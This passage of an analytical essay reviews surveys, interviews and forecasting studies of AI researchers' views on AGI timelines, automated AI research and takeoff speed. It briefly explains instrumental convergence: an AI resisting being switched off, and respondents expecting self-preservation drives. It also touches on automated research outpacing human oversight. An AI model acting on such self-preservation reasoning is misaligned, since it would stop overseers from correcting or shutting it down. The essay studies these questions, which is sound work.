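The choice of invitees is a bigger problem for the AGI dates than the memos are. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 has little reason to build a career around it, so a meeting of safety leaders will include few such people, however fairly the organisers choose. The disputed memos were about people using AI to seize power. They could easily have swayed answers about funding, but are unlikely to have changed estimates of the year in which robots can do most jobs.

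An older survey shows how much a few respondents can matter. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* reports that respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave an average of 80%, compared with 28% for those who named another employer.

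Only five of the 27 people who named an employer (19%) were from MIRI, but they raise the group's average by nearly ten points, to about 37%. Bensinger's MIRI colleagues made up only about 15% of the people contacted.

For *What is the alignment community thinking*, CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, put the same statements to a panel of 14 researchers and to readers of an online forum. One statement was that work on "s-risks" (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) matters more at the margin than work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum −1.2. A reader pointed out that about five of the 14 panelists seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or the possible sentience of AI, and CaML agreed that the panel leaned that way.

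Surveys of similar groups can produce different estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that the median chance of an AI catastrophe in the August 2020 survey was about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Nine months later, Bensinger's other question, about the harm from too little technical safety research, had a median answer of 20%. At least four organisations, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, received both surveys. Bensinger's wording also covered futures in which humanity survives but does much worse than it could have, and opinion may have shifted a little between the surveys.

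### The distance between 2033 and 2047

The conference authors' date for even odds of high-level machine intelligence was 2047, 14 years later than the summit's 2033. It would be easy to conclude that safety people are 14 years more impatient than everyone else. But the two surveys differ in nearly every respect:

| | Conference authors | Summit attendees |
|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | October 2023 | February 2026 |
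| What machines must be able to do | Every task | More than 90% of job roles |
| Form of the answers | Half named years, half gave probabilities | All named years |
| How the group figure was made | Averaged curves | Median of individual years |
| Even odds | 2047 | 2033 |

Part of the gap comes from the form of the answers. The summit attendees all named years, and the conference authors who also named years gave even odds by 2040. Comparing only these two groups cuts the gap from 14 years to seven.

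The 28 months between the surveys could easily explain that seven-year difference. Conference authors gave a date 13 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, and AI has since done things they had expected to take much longer. They probably would not have still said 2047 if asked in February 2026.

The effect of the definition is less clear. Leaving out the hardest tenth of jobs can only make the date earlier, perhaps by a lot if the last few jobs take decades. But the summit organisers asked about whole job roles, which may make the date later. When AI Impacts asked about whole occupations instead of tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. Averaging curves also tends to give a later year than taking the median.

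The remaining difference is who responded. Safety leaders very likely expect AGI earlier than the average conference author, at least partly because expecting it soon draws people into the field. But the other differences between these two surveys are large enough to explain the whole gap, so the surveys can't show how much earlier safety leaders expect AGI.

### An early date is compatible with a slow takeoff

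Two attendees could both answer 2033 in the survey while disagreeing completely about the feedback loop. One might think AI systems will take over AI research in 2030, improve themselves very quickly, and solve robotics along the way. The other might expect no acceleration and think the present rate of progress is enough to reach 90% of jobs by 2033.

The definition makes this worse because it includes so much physical work. Chan and colleagues expect that AI research may be among the first jobs to be automated, because the work is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own workflows best. If so, any intelligence explosion would start some years before AGI as the summit defined it, and the date of AGI would partly depend on how the explosion went. According to some extrapolations of recent trends, which Chan and colleagues call tentative, AI will be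 able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Someone who accepts that and still expects AGI in 2033 is allowing about five years between the automation of such projects and the automation of most jobs. They may expect a weak feedback loop, or a strong one that has to wait for factories to build robots.

Reaching AGI also doesn't guarantee that progress speeds up, since new advances may get harder to find too quickly for AGI to compensate. Chan and colleagues add that even AI far better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress in general by much, because running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and meeting regulations all take time.

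A researcher who gives a late date can still expect a fast takeoff. They might answer 2045 because they think one important idea is still missing, but expect everything to change within months once somebody finds it.

The summit's median dates for a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI were 2030 and 2033. The three-year gap measures how unsure respondents were about when AGI will arrive, so it isn't a takeoff forecast either. Someone who knew the exact day would give the same date for both, and could still expect the following decade to be uneventful.

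### Tools and agents

Deeper beliefs about AI may separate safety researchers from other researchers on takeoff, if early dates don't. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) put the same statements to safety researchers, academics and people in industry. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field, who later led the interviews with Douglas and Krueger, emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part.

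Field found two clusters of opinion. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to think that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

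These clusters group beliefs rather than people, so one respondent can hold beliefs from both. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements, even though the statements belong to opposite clusters.

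On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers averaged 1.9 for "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", against 3.2 for academics. They also agreed more that existing methods can produce AGI (3.6 against 2.4). These results are weak evidence about the field, because the safety researchers were only about 9% of the sample and most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. All nine of their published averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered.

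Field also tested respondents' familiarity with ideas from the safety literature, including "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. For example, being switched off would prevent a system from finishing almost any task, so it may resist that whatever its task is. Only 21% of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, and another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" it, which is too strong.

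Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, though the correlation was only −0.23. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the literature. That may be true, but the correlation has other possible explanations. People who already worry about AI read about it, and people who join a safety fellowship learn the vocabulary and make worried friends at the same time. Seven or eight very concerned safety researchers who know all the terms could produce part of the correlation by themselves.

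A sceptic could use the same reasoning to conclude that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works, since Field found that the more concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts. The correlation doesn't establish either conclusion. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, far more than knew the name for the argument.

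Field also ran a small experiment, which can separate these explanations better than a correlation can. Participants were randomly assigned to read one of four passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 per passage, so it could have detected only a large effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is also very different from years of reading. Still, if unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, a clear explanation from a leading researcher should have made more difference.

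## Interviews with 25 researchers at companies and universities

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers about what they expected once AI could do AI research, and often asked what evidence would change their minds. The participants came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. The interviews give the researchers' reasons, which surveys seldom collect alongside probabilities. Two slightly older sets of interviews, with eight and five researchers, cover in more detail the daily work of AI research and how much it could speed up.

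### How the study worked

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part, nearly the same rate as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. They found some through contacts from an AI safety training programme, asked interviewees to recommend people who might see things differently, and deliberately included contrarians. This non-random selection is a sensible way to collect arguments, but the share of participants who hold a view is a poor estimate of the share of the field that holds it.

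The questions may also have steered some answers. Interviewers told participants that some thinkers expect an intelligence explosion, then asked whether they expected one too and whether they were "skeptical of parts". Interviewers also asked whether automated AI research might significantly amplify other risks. Doubts about parts of the argument and worries about amplified risks were both among the most common findings.

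Field alone devised the categories for sorting the transcripts, and an AI model did some of the sorting. For example, one prompt told the model to find everything a participant had said about whether companies would release their research-capable models and to copy the relevant quotations. The model also had to give the participant a code from 0 (no clear position) to 3 (expects public release) and note whether the participant had stated the view outright or only implied it. The team didn't measure how often a second person would have chosen the same codes, so small differences between the counts mean little.

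### From coding help to full automation

Seventeen participants described roughly the same sequence. At first, AI tools speed up programming while people still direct and check everything. Later, AI systems handle whole pieces of a research project and people set the overall direction. Finally, AI systems run complete cycles of research by themselves. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a follow-up essay on the interviews, gives a test for this last stage, which is whether results improve when people stop supervising. A professor at a Chinese university expected companies to remove people "by all means" once people became the bottleneck.

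One company researcher argued that coding comes first because a model that is very good at coding is already most of the way to being good at machine-learning research. The researcher added that such a model may need only a little more work to become superhuman at that research.

Participants disagreed about whether current trends will lead to the last stage. According to Field, 21 gave a clear view, and 12 of those expected the trends to continue until AI systems could match human AI researchers. The rest saw large obstacles, which one participant said would take a "quantum leap" to overcome. Most researchers at frontier companies expected the trends to continue that far. Academics and people who had left frontier companies were divided, and those at non-profits or elsewhere in industry mostly saw major obstacles.

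Researchers' answers didn't always depend on whether they worked at a company or a university. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. The professor described much of AI research as an enormous search through the choices that go into training a model, which AI could do with enough computing power.

Believers often cited a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete on its own, measured by how long they take a person. One company researcher noted that this length seemed to have doubled every four months since 2024, and that about five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours, a working week. At that rate, it would reach 40 hours in 20 months, in spring 2027. The researcher treated this as a planning assumption, and an AI system that can do a week of someone's work is still far from replacing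 a research team.

### Having ideas and carrying them out

Fifteen participants distinguished choosing what to investigate from carrying out the investigation, and they often expected choosing to be harder for AI. The distinction matters because the two tasks take different amounts of time. Eight researchers interviewed in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) described coming up with hypotheses as essential but relatively quick, whereas writing and debugging code took a lot of time, even for senior people.

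*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), the full report on the interviews, sorts researchers' tasks by how easily AI could take them over. The easier ones include writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs, while setting the research direction and interpreting results are among the harder ones because they require reasoning about new situations. The interviewees disagreed about tasks in between, such as planning the details of an experiment or making a large system run efficiently. AI could therefore save researchers most of their working hours while people still decide what to work on and what the results mean.

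A PhD student at Stanford gave Field and colleagues the most developed argument that ideas will hold AI back. The student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, but even experts with decades of experience can't reliably tell in advance which are which. Machine-learning models learn what is typical in their data, so they should be particularly bad at finding the rare exceptions. Field adds that it is hard to train models to judge ideas, because there is no answer key for which hypotheses will prove important, whereas a programmer can check at once whether code runs.

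Two participants thought AI would easily produce ideas but would struggle to reject the bad ones. A company researcher who was much more confident about self-improvement also considered judgement the key threshold. This researcher thought models had recently begun to cross it, because they could now evaluate and rank their own answers, and argued that once they do this well enough, human time will stop limiting progress.

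The student and the company researcher were talking about different kinds of judgement. A model can often check an answer to a mathematics problem in seconds, but testing a new training method may take weeks of experiments on expensive chips. A model that is excellent at checking answers could still be mediocre at predicting whether a training method will work.

The same student, however, expected that within one or two years AI systems would find significantly more efficient ways to do pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. So even a researcher who doubts that AI will have groundbreaking ideas may expect it to speed up AI research considerably. How far the speed-up goes depends on whether AI progress comes mainly from rare breakthroughs or from steady, smaller improvements.

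### Waiting for experiments

Participants mentioned computing power more often than any other constraint, in 11 of the 25 interviews. Some saw it as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, and others as a physical limit that could prevent explosive growth. Five mentioned data, and one of them thought it would set the upper limit on self-improvement.

In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies about how much the shortage of computing power would matter. They published the results in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewees imagined that their company had replaced each employee with 30 equally skilled AI copies that thought 30 times as fast, multiplying research labour by 900. In this scenario, computing power for experiments would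 keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough extra to run the copies.

The interviewees then estimated how long it would take to make a given number of years' worth of progress:

| Researcher | Progress at the normal pace, and time needed in the scenario | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4–5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5×; 2–2.5×; 3× |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3× |
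| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20× |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3–4 | 10×; 2.5–3.3× |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1–2 | 3×; 5–10× |

Forethought summarises the estimates as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times, but they also differ in whether the pace would rise or fall over time. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take less than four months and the next seven years' worth to take about three years, which is only two or two and a half times the normal pace. Researcher 5 expected progress to accelerate, with three years' worth in the first year and at least seven in the second. Researcher 4 therefore expected the first three years' worth sooner than Researcher 5 did, but the full ten years' worth later.

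The 2022 AI Impacts answers on researcher effort, extended to 900 times the labour, imply a speed-up of only about 17 times. Four of the five interviewees gave lower figures, mainly because experiments would still take time to run. One said experiments were already queuing for computing power, so extra researchers would mostly make the queue longer.

The copies could partly avoid the queue by running smaller experiments, which need little compute and are limited mainly by the time it takes to code them. But some methods work only at scale. One interviewee pointed out that training on human feedback might do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2, though it works on the much larger GPT-3 and GPT-4. Estimates of what the company could gain by shrinking experiments wherever possible ranged from a 5% to a tenfold speed-up. One researcher guessed that allocating people and chips better would bring a gain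 of 10 to 100 times, while another said it "doesn't matter very much".

The interviewers found the five through their own professional networks, and thought they best represented researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Such researchers might have been expected to give high estimates, which makes the lower ones more interesting. But the scenario supplies a single large increase in labour and doesn't specify that better models will replace the copies, which would close the feedback loop. One interviewee suggested something like this, in which the copies would work on hard problems, the company would train its next model on what they produced, and the process would repeat.

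### Possible but not explosive

Only two of the 25 participants in the 2025 interviews clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement, although Field and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that all but one accepted the possibility. But 16 transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth, so at least 14 participants voiced such doubts without clearly rejecting self-improvement.

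A researcher can believe in recursive self-improvement without believing in an explosion. Suppose the first AI-built model is 50% better at AI research than the model before it, the next is 25% better, the one after that 12.5%, and so on. Every model helps to build its successor, indefinitely, but none becomes even two and a half times as good as the one that started the process. Field similarly reports that participants accepted that AI can improve AI development, but disputed whether the improvements would compound into a runaway process, and how soon.

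Others doubted that the change would be sudden. A researcher at a frontier company objected to an "all or nothing view" in which nothing is happening now and one day somebody gets self-improvement to work. This researcher thought the change was much more gradual. Someone who expects gradual change could still expect the total acceleration to be very large.

The 16 transcripts counted as sceptical probably include some that express only mild doubts. The interviewer had invited participants to say which parts of the argument they doubted, and a transcript counted if the person expressed scepticism at any point. Sixteen transcripts also mention constraints such as computing power or data. Someone who accepted the argument but said chips might slow progress could have been counted with someone who rejected it entirely.

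### How many saw a serious risk

In the study's best-known result, 20 of the 25 participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The paper's summary includes this figure, and Field repeats it in the follow-up. But the paper also has a chart that places each participant under "minimal concern", "serious risk" or "primary AI risk". In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) read the chart as placing 14 participants in the last two categories.

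Different definitions don't easily explain the gap. "One of the most severe and urgent" risks is a stronger description than a "serious" risk, so fewer participants should agree with it, yet its reported count is higher (20, compared with 14). If the chart is right, 11 participants had minimal concern. Field and colleagues describe the unconcerned participants as largely academics, which is possible, since the sample included nine academics.

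In 18 transcripts, participants describe automated research as dangerous because it would make other dangers arrive sooner. If only 14 participants saw a serious risk, at least four of those 18 must be in the "minimal concern" category. This is plausible because the interviewer asked directly about amplified risks, and a participant can explain how something would be dangerous without thinking it likely. In 17 transcripts, participants mention the related fear that AI would advance faster than institutions could understand or respond. A majority saw a serious risk on either count, but the chart supports "just over half", not "four in five".

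### Why companies and universities disagree

All the participants at frontier companies had thought about automated research and said their colleagues discussed it regularly. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics often said they had given the subject little thought. The Stanford PhD student doubted whether most AI researchers think about it at all.

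Participants offered several reasons for this split. One was that people at the companies had watched progress up close. One of them recalled critics' arguments from two and four years earlier about what AI couldn't do, and said they had "just turned out to be false". Having seen several such predictions fail, company staff may give less weight to new ones.

Company participants also acknowledged that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Field mentions that the companies offer enormous salaries, large research budgets, and a chance to influence the technology. The companies may therefore have many believers mainly because believers applied, rather than because of what researchers saw after arriving.

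Academic norms discourage talk of an intelligence explosion. A professor said that scepticism is part of the culture and that people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Another participant said that anyone who brings up the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a third mentioned the fear of losing funding. Conitzer, an academic AI researcher, traces the caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much. Academics responded by valuing rigorous results over predictions. Less than a decade ago, Conitzer was startled when a stranger sat down and immediately asked when the intelligence explosion would happen.

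Conitzer thinks academics are still a bit more cautious, but finds they can now name few concrete tasks that AI surely won't do soon. Some say AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, yet they carry on with their lives as before. The subject is also becoming more respectable. ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted a 2026 workshop on AI with recursive self-improvement.

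More sceptical participants said that investors reward frontier companies for ambitious promises, while reviewers discourage academics from making them. These incentives explain companies' public announcements better than the interviews, in which company staff spoke anonymously and had no need to impress investors. Staff might still have come to believe what their employers say in public.

These explanations can all be true at once, but outsiders should respond to them differently. They should move towards the company researchers' view if its confidence comes from what those researchers have seen, and discount it if the confidence comes from who joins the companies or who pays them. The reasons for academic caution matter too, because a norm that once protected the field from hype may also stop people from following an argument to an uncomfortable conclusion. The four former company employees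 had seen the work from inside and no longer had the same employer. Their views on the path to automation were mixed, but four people are too few to show which explanation is right.

### Views from China and Europe

Field and colleagues report widespread scepticism in China about an intelligence explosion, and call their evidence on other countries speculative. Their main source is the professor at a Chinese university, who said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, think one is impossible or years away. The professor also said Chinese AI companies are interested in applications and profit rather than in AI that transforms the world.

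Most Weibo users are not AI researchers, and the professor, who predicted that companies would try to remove people from AI research entirely, evidently didn't share their view. AI Impacts also found that researchers educated in Asia gave earlier dates for human-level AI. That fits poorly with the idea of Asian scepticism, although the finding concerns a different question and covers far more than China.

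Several participants with European perspectives, mainly from Germany and the United Kingdom, were also sceptical, and one PhD student contrasted Europe with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". But most frontier companies are in or near Silicon Valley, and the sample is too small to separate the effect of living in Europe from that of not working at a frontier company.

### The predictions a year later

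In August 2026, Field wrote that AI had passed some of the milestones participants had suggested, and gave three examples. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had matched top human performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The company Sakana had built an "AI Scientist" whose papers passed peer review at a workshop. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had set up an AI agent that edits training code, trains a model, keeps the change if it helps, and starts again.

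Only Karpathy's example shows progress since the interviews. The two companies announced their Olympiad results in July 2025, the month before the interviews began, and one participant cited them as recent news. Sakana announced its first accepted workshop paper in March 2025.

The prediction that coding would come first has held up much better. Bodkin and colleagues report that by 2026 AI was writing at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also cite Anthropic's figures for August, in which AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the company's R&D work. Anthropic had therefore reached the middle stage of the expected sequence within a year. Participants disagreed about whether the gains will compound in the final stage, and that question remains open.

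Owen's eight researchers made predictions for the five years to 2029, and progress has been faster than most of them expected. Two thought that by then AI agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which could automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

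Owen also showed the eight researchers some test tasks for AI. In one, an AI system had to replace a component of a language model with a more efficient version, retrain the model and measure the result. Six thought AI that could do such tasks would automate a substantial part of their work, and six doubted that AI would reach that level soon. By August 2026, AI was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's R&D work, so the two more optimistic researchers were closest, though they may also have underestimated the pace of progress.

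Doing individual tasks faster doesn't speed up overall progress by the same amount. Field reports that Anthropic's engineers write eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools, but that the company doubts this makes them eight times as productive. One of Owen's participants had similarly warned that hours saved could badly misstate the overall effect, because some tasks matter far more to a project than others.

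Participants in the 2025 interviews also predicted what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models for themselves, four expected public release, and six expected something in between, such as selling a weaker version. The main arguments for keeping the models internal were that release would help competitors and that chips used to serve customers couldn't be used for research. One participant estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. But companies also need revenue, and a startup founder thought having to keep raising billions from investors would force them to release their best models.

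So far, companies seem to delay releasing models more often than they withhold them entirely. Bodkin and colleagues note that frontier companies used models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing them publicly. Even a delay adds to the split between companies and universities, because academics have to judge how well AI does research from older models than the ones company staff use.

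## Two forecasting studies: the METR pilot and the LEAP panel

Forecasting studies ask people for the probability of a defined event by a set date. Their answers are more specific than an interviewee's prediction of "gradual" change, which could describe many different futures. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict and how they could improve, has helped run two such studies that bear on automated AI research. In a small pilot with METR from August 2025, people forecast the acceleration itself. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is far larger but has mostly covered AI's abilities and effects. Both include superforecasters.

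### Separating speed from dates

Suppose two forecasters, Clara and Dev, each give an 8% chance that AI progress will triple in speed before 2029. Clara thinks AI has a 10% chance of matching top researchers in time, and that progress has an 80% chance of tripling in speed if it does. Dev thinks AI has an 80% chance of matching top researchers in time, but that progress has only a 10% chance of tripling in speed if it does. If neither thinks progress could triple in speed any other way, both forecasts come to 8%, even though Clara and Dev hold opposite views about takeoff speed.

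A conditional forecast shows the difference. If both must assume that AI matches top researchers by 2027, Clara answers 80% and Dev answers 10%. Neither can give a low answer just because they doubt that AI will reach that level by then.

A conditional forecast can reflect correlation rather than causation. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of an American election. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue into the next year, so a forecaster should expect a bad economy if the Democrats win, even if their victory does no harm. Similarly, if AI matches top researchers by 2027, progress has probably been fast already, with plenty of chips and fewer obstacles than people feared. A forecaster could expect more rapid progress for those reasons alone, so a high answer doesn't prove belief in the feedback loop.

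### The event in the METR pilot

METR and FRI recruited eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. METR wanted to know what a strong result on tests of AI research ability would imply, because people who accept the same test score disagree about what would follow. In METR's short version of the main question, participants assume that AI matches top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027 and estimate the chance that AI progress more than triples in speed.

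The exact event is a two-year period before 2029 in which "effective compute" grows by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It measures how much more computing power than the older model used a team would have needed to match a newer model with the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

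It is hard to tell when two very different models have "the same performance". Earlier research often measured performance by how well a model predicts text, which misses gains from later training, such as the training that produces reasoning models. METR and FRI instead used a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. Participants therefore had to predict both the progress and how the panel would judge it.

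The two-year requirement rules out short bursts. In the earlier example, Ana expected fivefold speed for six months and then the old pace, which gives four years' worth of progress in two years, but the event requires six. Ben's five years at the faster pace would easily qualify if they started early enough.

The deadline also makes the event harder to reach than "threefold" suggests. Any two-year period that ends before 2029 must start by the beginning of 2027. If AI matched top researchers only at the end of 2027, and progress until then had kept to its old pace, 2028 alone would need five years' worth of progress at that pace. In that case, even someone confident that progress would triple as soon as AI caught up would have to answer "no". The answers therefore still depend on when respondents expect AI to catch up, despite the conditional wording.

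### Answers before and after the hypothetical tests

Without assuming any particular test results, the median expert gave the event a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought a large acceleration in the supply of computing power was unlikely. They saw more scope for sudden gains in post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training. That view fits the software loop better than the hardware loop.

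Participants also gave forecasts on the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. This narrowed the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5, and METR concludes that seeing such a result would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. Even under this assumption, the typical forecaster in either group thought a threefold acceleration by the deadline was unlikely.

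The experts' median probability rises only from 20% to 20.5% when they assume AI passes the test, which is odd. A person's overall probability is a weighted average of the probability if AI passes and the probability if it doesn't, so someone who gave these two figures must be almost certain that AI will pass or think that passing makes hardly any difference. A superforecaster who goes from 8% to 18% can give AI at most a 44% chance of passing. Medians don't have to follow this rule, so the experts' tiny change may just reflect whose answers fell in the middle of a group of eight.

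The participants thought they would learn much less from an easier hypothetical test, RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that take a person about a day. Both groups said they would learn little about acceleration from a score above human performance, and many expected AI to achieve one by 2027 anyway. One participant called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario". Another warned that developers would train for the test, perhaps without meaning to, and improve the score without improving the broader skill. A third cited Owen's interviews with AI researchers and thought that RE-Bench did not test the novelty and open-ended planning that would speed up research a lot.

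The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not under a stronger assumption, that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained far more sceptical. To replace researchers, AI would have to choose what to work on, which many of Field's interviewees thought would be the hardest part of research to automate. The sceptical superforecasters may have been thinking of other constraints, such as computing power for experiments, that would remain even if AI replaced every researcher.

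### From faster research to upheaval

The two groups disagreed much more about what an acceleration would do to the world. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving in a single year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%.

Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so the gap between them remained. For example, doubling estimates of 0.4% and 18% still leaves 0.8% against 36%. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were divided on whether it implied AGI, and they thought that technical and physical barriers and human intervention would keep the consequences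 within familiar limits. FRI has separately studied why forecasters concerned about AI disagree with sceptical ones. In this pilot, takeoff speed explains little of the disagreement.

These numbers come from 18 people, eight of them experts. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant subject, and three more had done machine-learning research. All eight had some experience forecasting AI trends, so they knew the arguments well, but METR says they don't represent AI experts in general. On several questions, participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently. Their reasons are therefore more useful than the exact medians.

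### The LEAP panel's forecasts on AI research

LEAP has a much larger sample than the pilot, though it can't answer the pilot's question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* lists more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters. Members of the public also answer. FRI surveys the panel monthly and plans to continue for three years. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the aim is to track what people believe about AI and why. The "median expert" is not a median AI researcher, because the experts include economists and policy specialists.

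The fourth survey, or wave, ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. According to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the organisers designed it around the idea that AI improving AI could lead to an explosion of capabilities. But none of the questions they highlight is about how much faster AI would progress. One is about AI's performance on hard programming problems, a possible early sign of acceleration. The rest are about company value, hiring and data centres, which an acceleration might affect or depend on.

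The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

The median expert expected modest growth in the value of leading AI companies per employee, from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030, or about 7% a year. Value per employee could multiply at a company whose AI systems had replaced most of its researchers. But share prices already reflect what investors expect, so even someone who predicts an explosion might forecast modest growth from a high starting point. The median expert was also unsure, and gave a 25% chance that the figure would reach $21 million or more as early as 2026.

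Panellists also forecast when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. The median year was 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters, and both groups gave a 5% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Such companies would be a striking sign of AI replacing skilled staff, though they could be in almost any industry, not necessarily AI.

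At the 15 largest technology companies, about 7% of new hires had a year's experience or less. Experts expected this share to be 7.8% in 2040 and superforecasters expected 10%, both well below the 15% of 2019 and 2023. Some panellists thought companies would use AI tools and contractors instead of junior staff, and others blamed the wider economy.

Experts expected the worldwide capacity of the largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and superforecasters expected 86. The experts' figure implies growth of about 17% a year, which does not suggest that the hardware loop is taking off. Panellists with similar forecasts had opposite reasons for them. Some saw high valuations and rapid construction as a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more revenue without hiring.

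### The programming forecast against the outcome

The programming forecast proved too low almost at once. FRI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so AI reached the level the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030 about five years early. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025 (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). The record in late 2026 was therefore at least 53%, nearly four times the forecast for that year.

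The test is small, which makes the miss look more dramatic than it was. A reader commented under FRI's post that the set had 15 problems, so a score of 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 added two to that total. Even so, an error of three problems in a few weeks is large when the forecast allowed five years for the same progress.

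Mathematics surprised forecasters even more. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most panellists', but AI reached 94% by September. The white paper gives a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Alexander notes that as recently as that summer, top forecasters, both human and AI, had put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at 5%. Todd reports that machine-learning researchers did no better, with a median forecast of about 2054 among more than 1,000 conference authors in a December 2024 AI Impacts survey.

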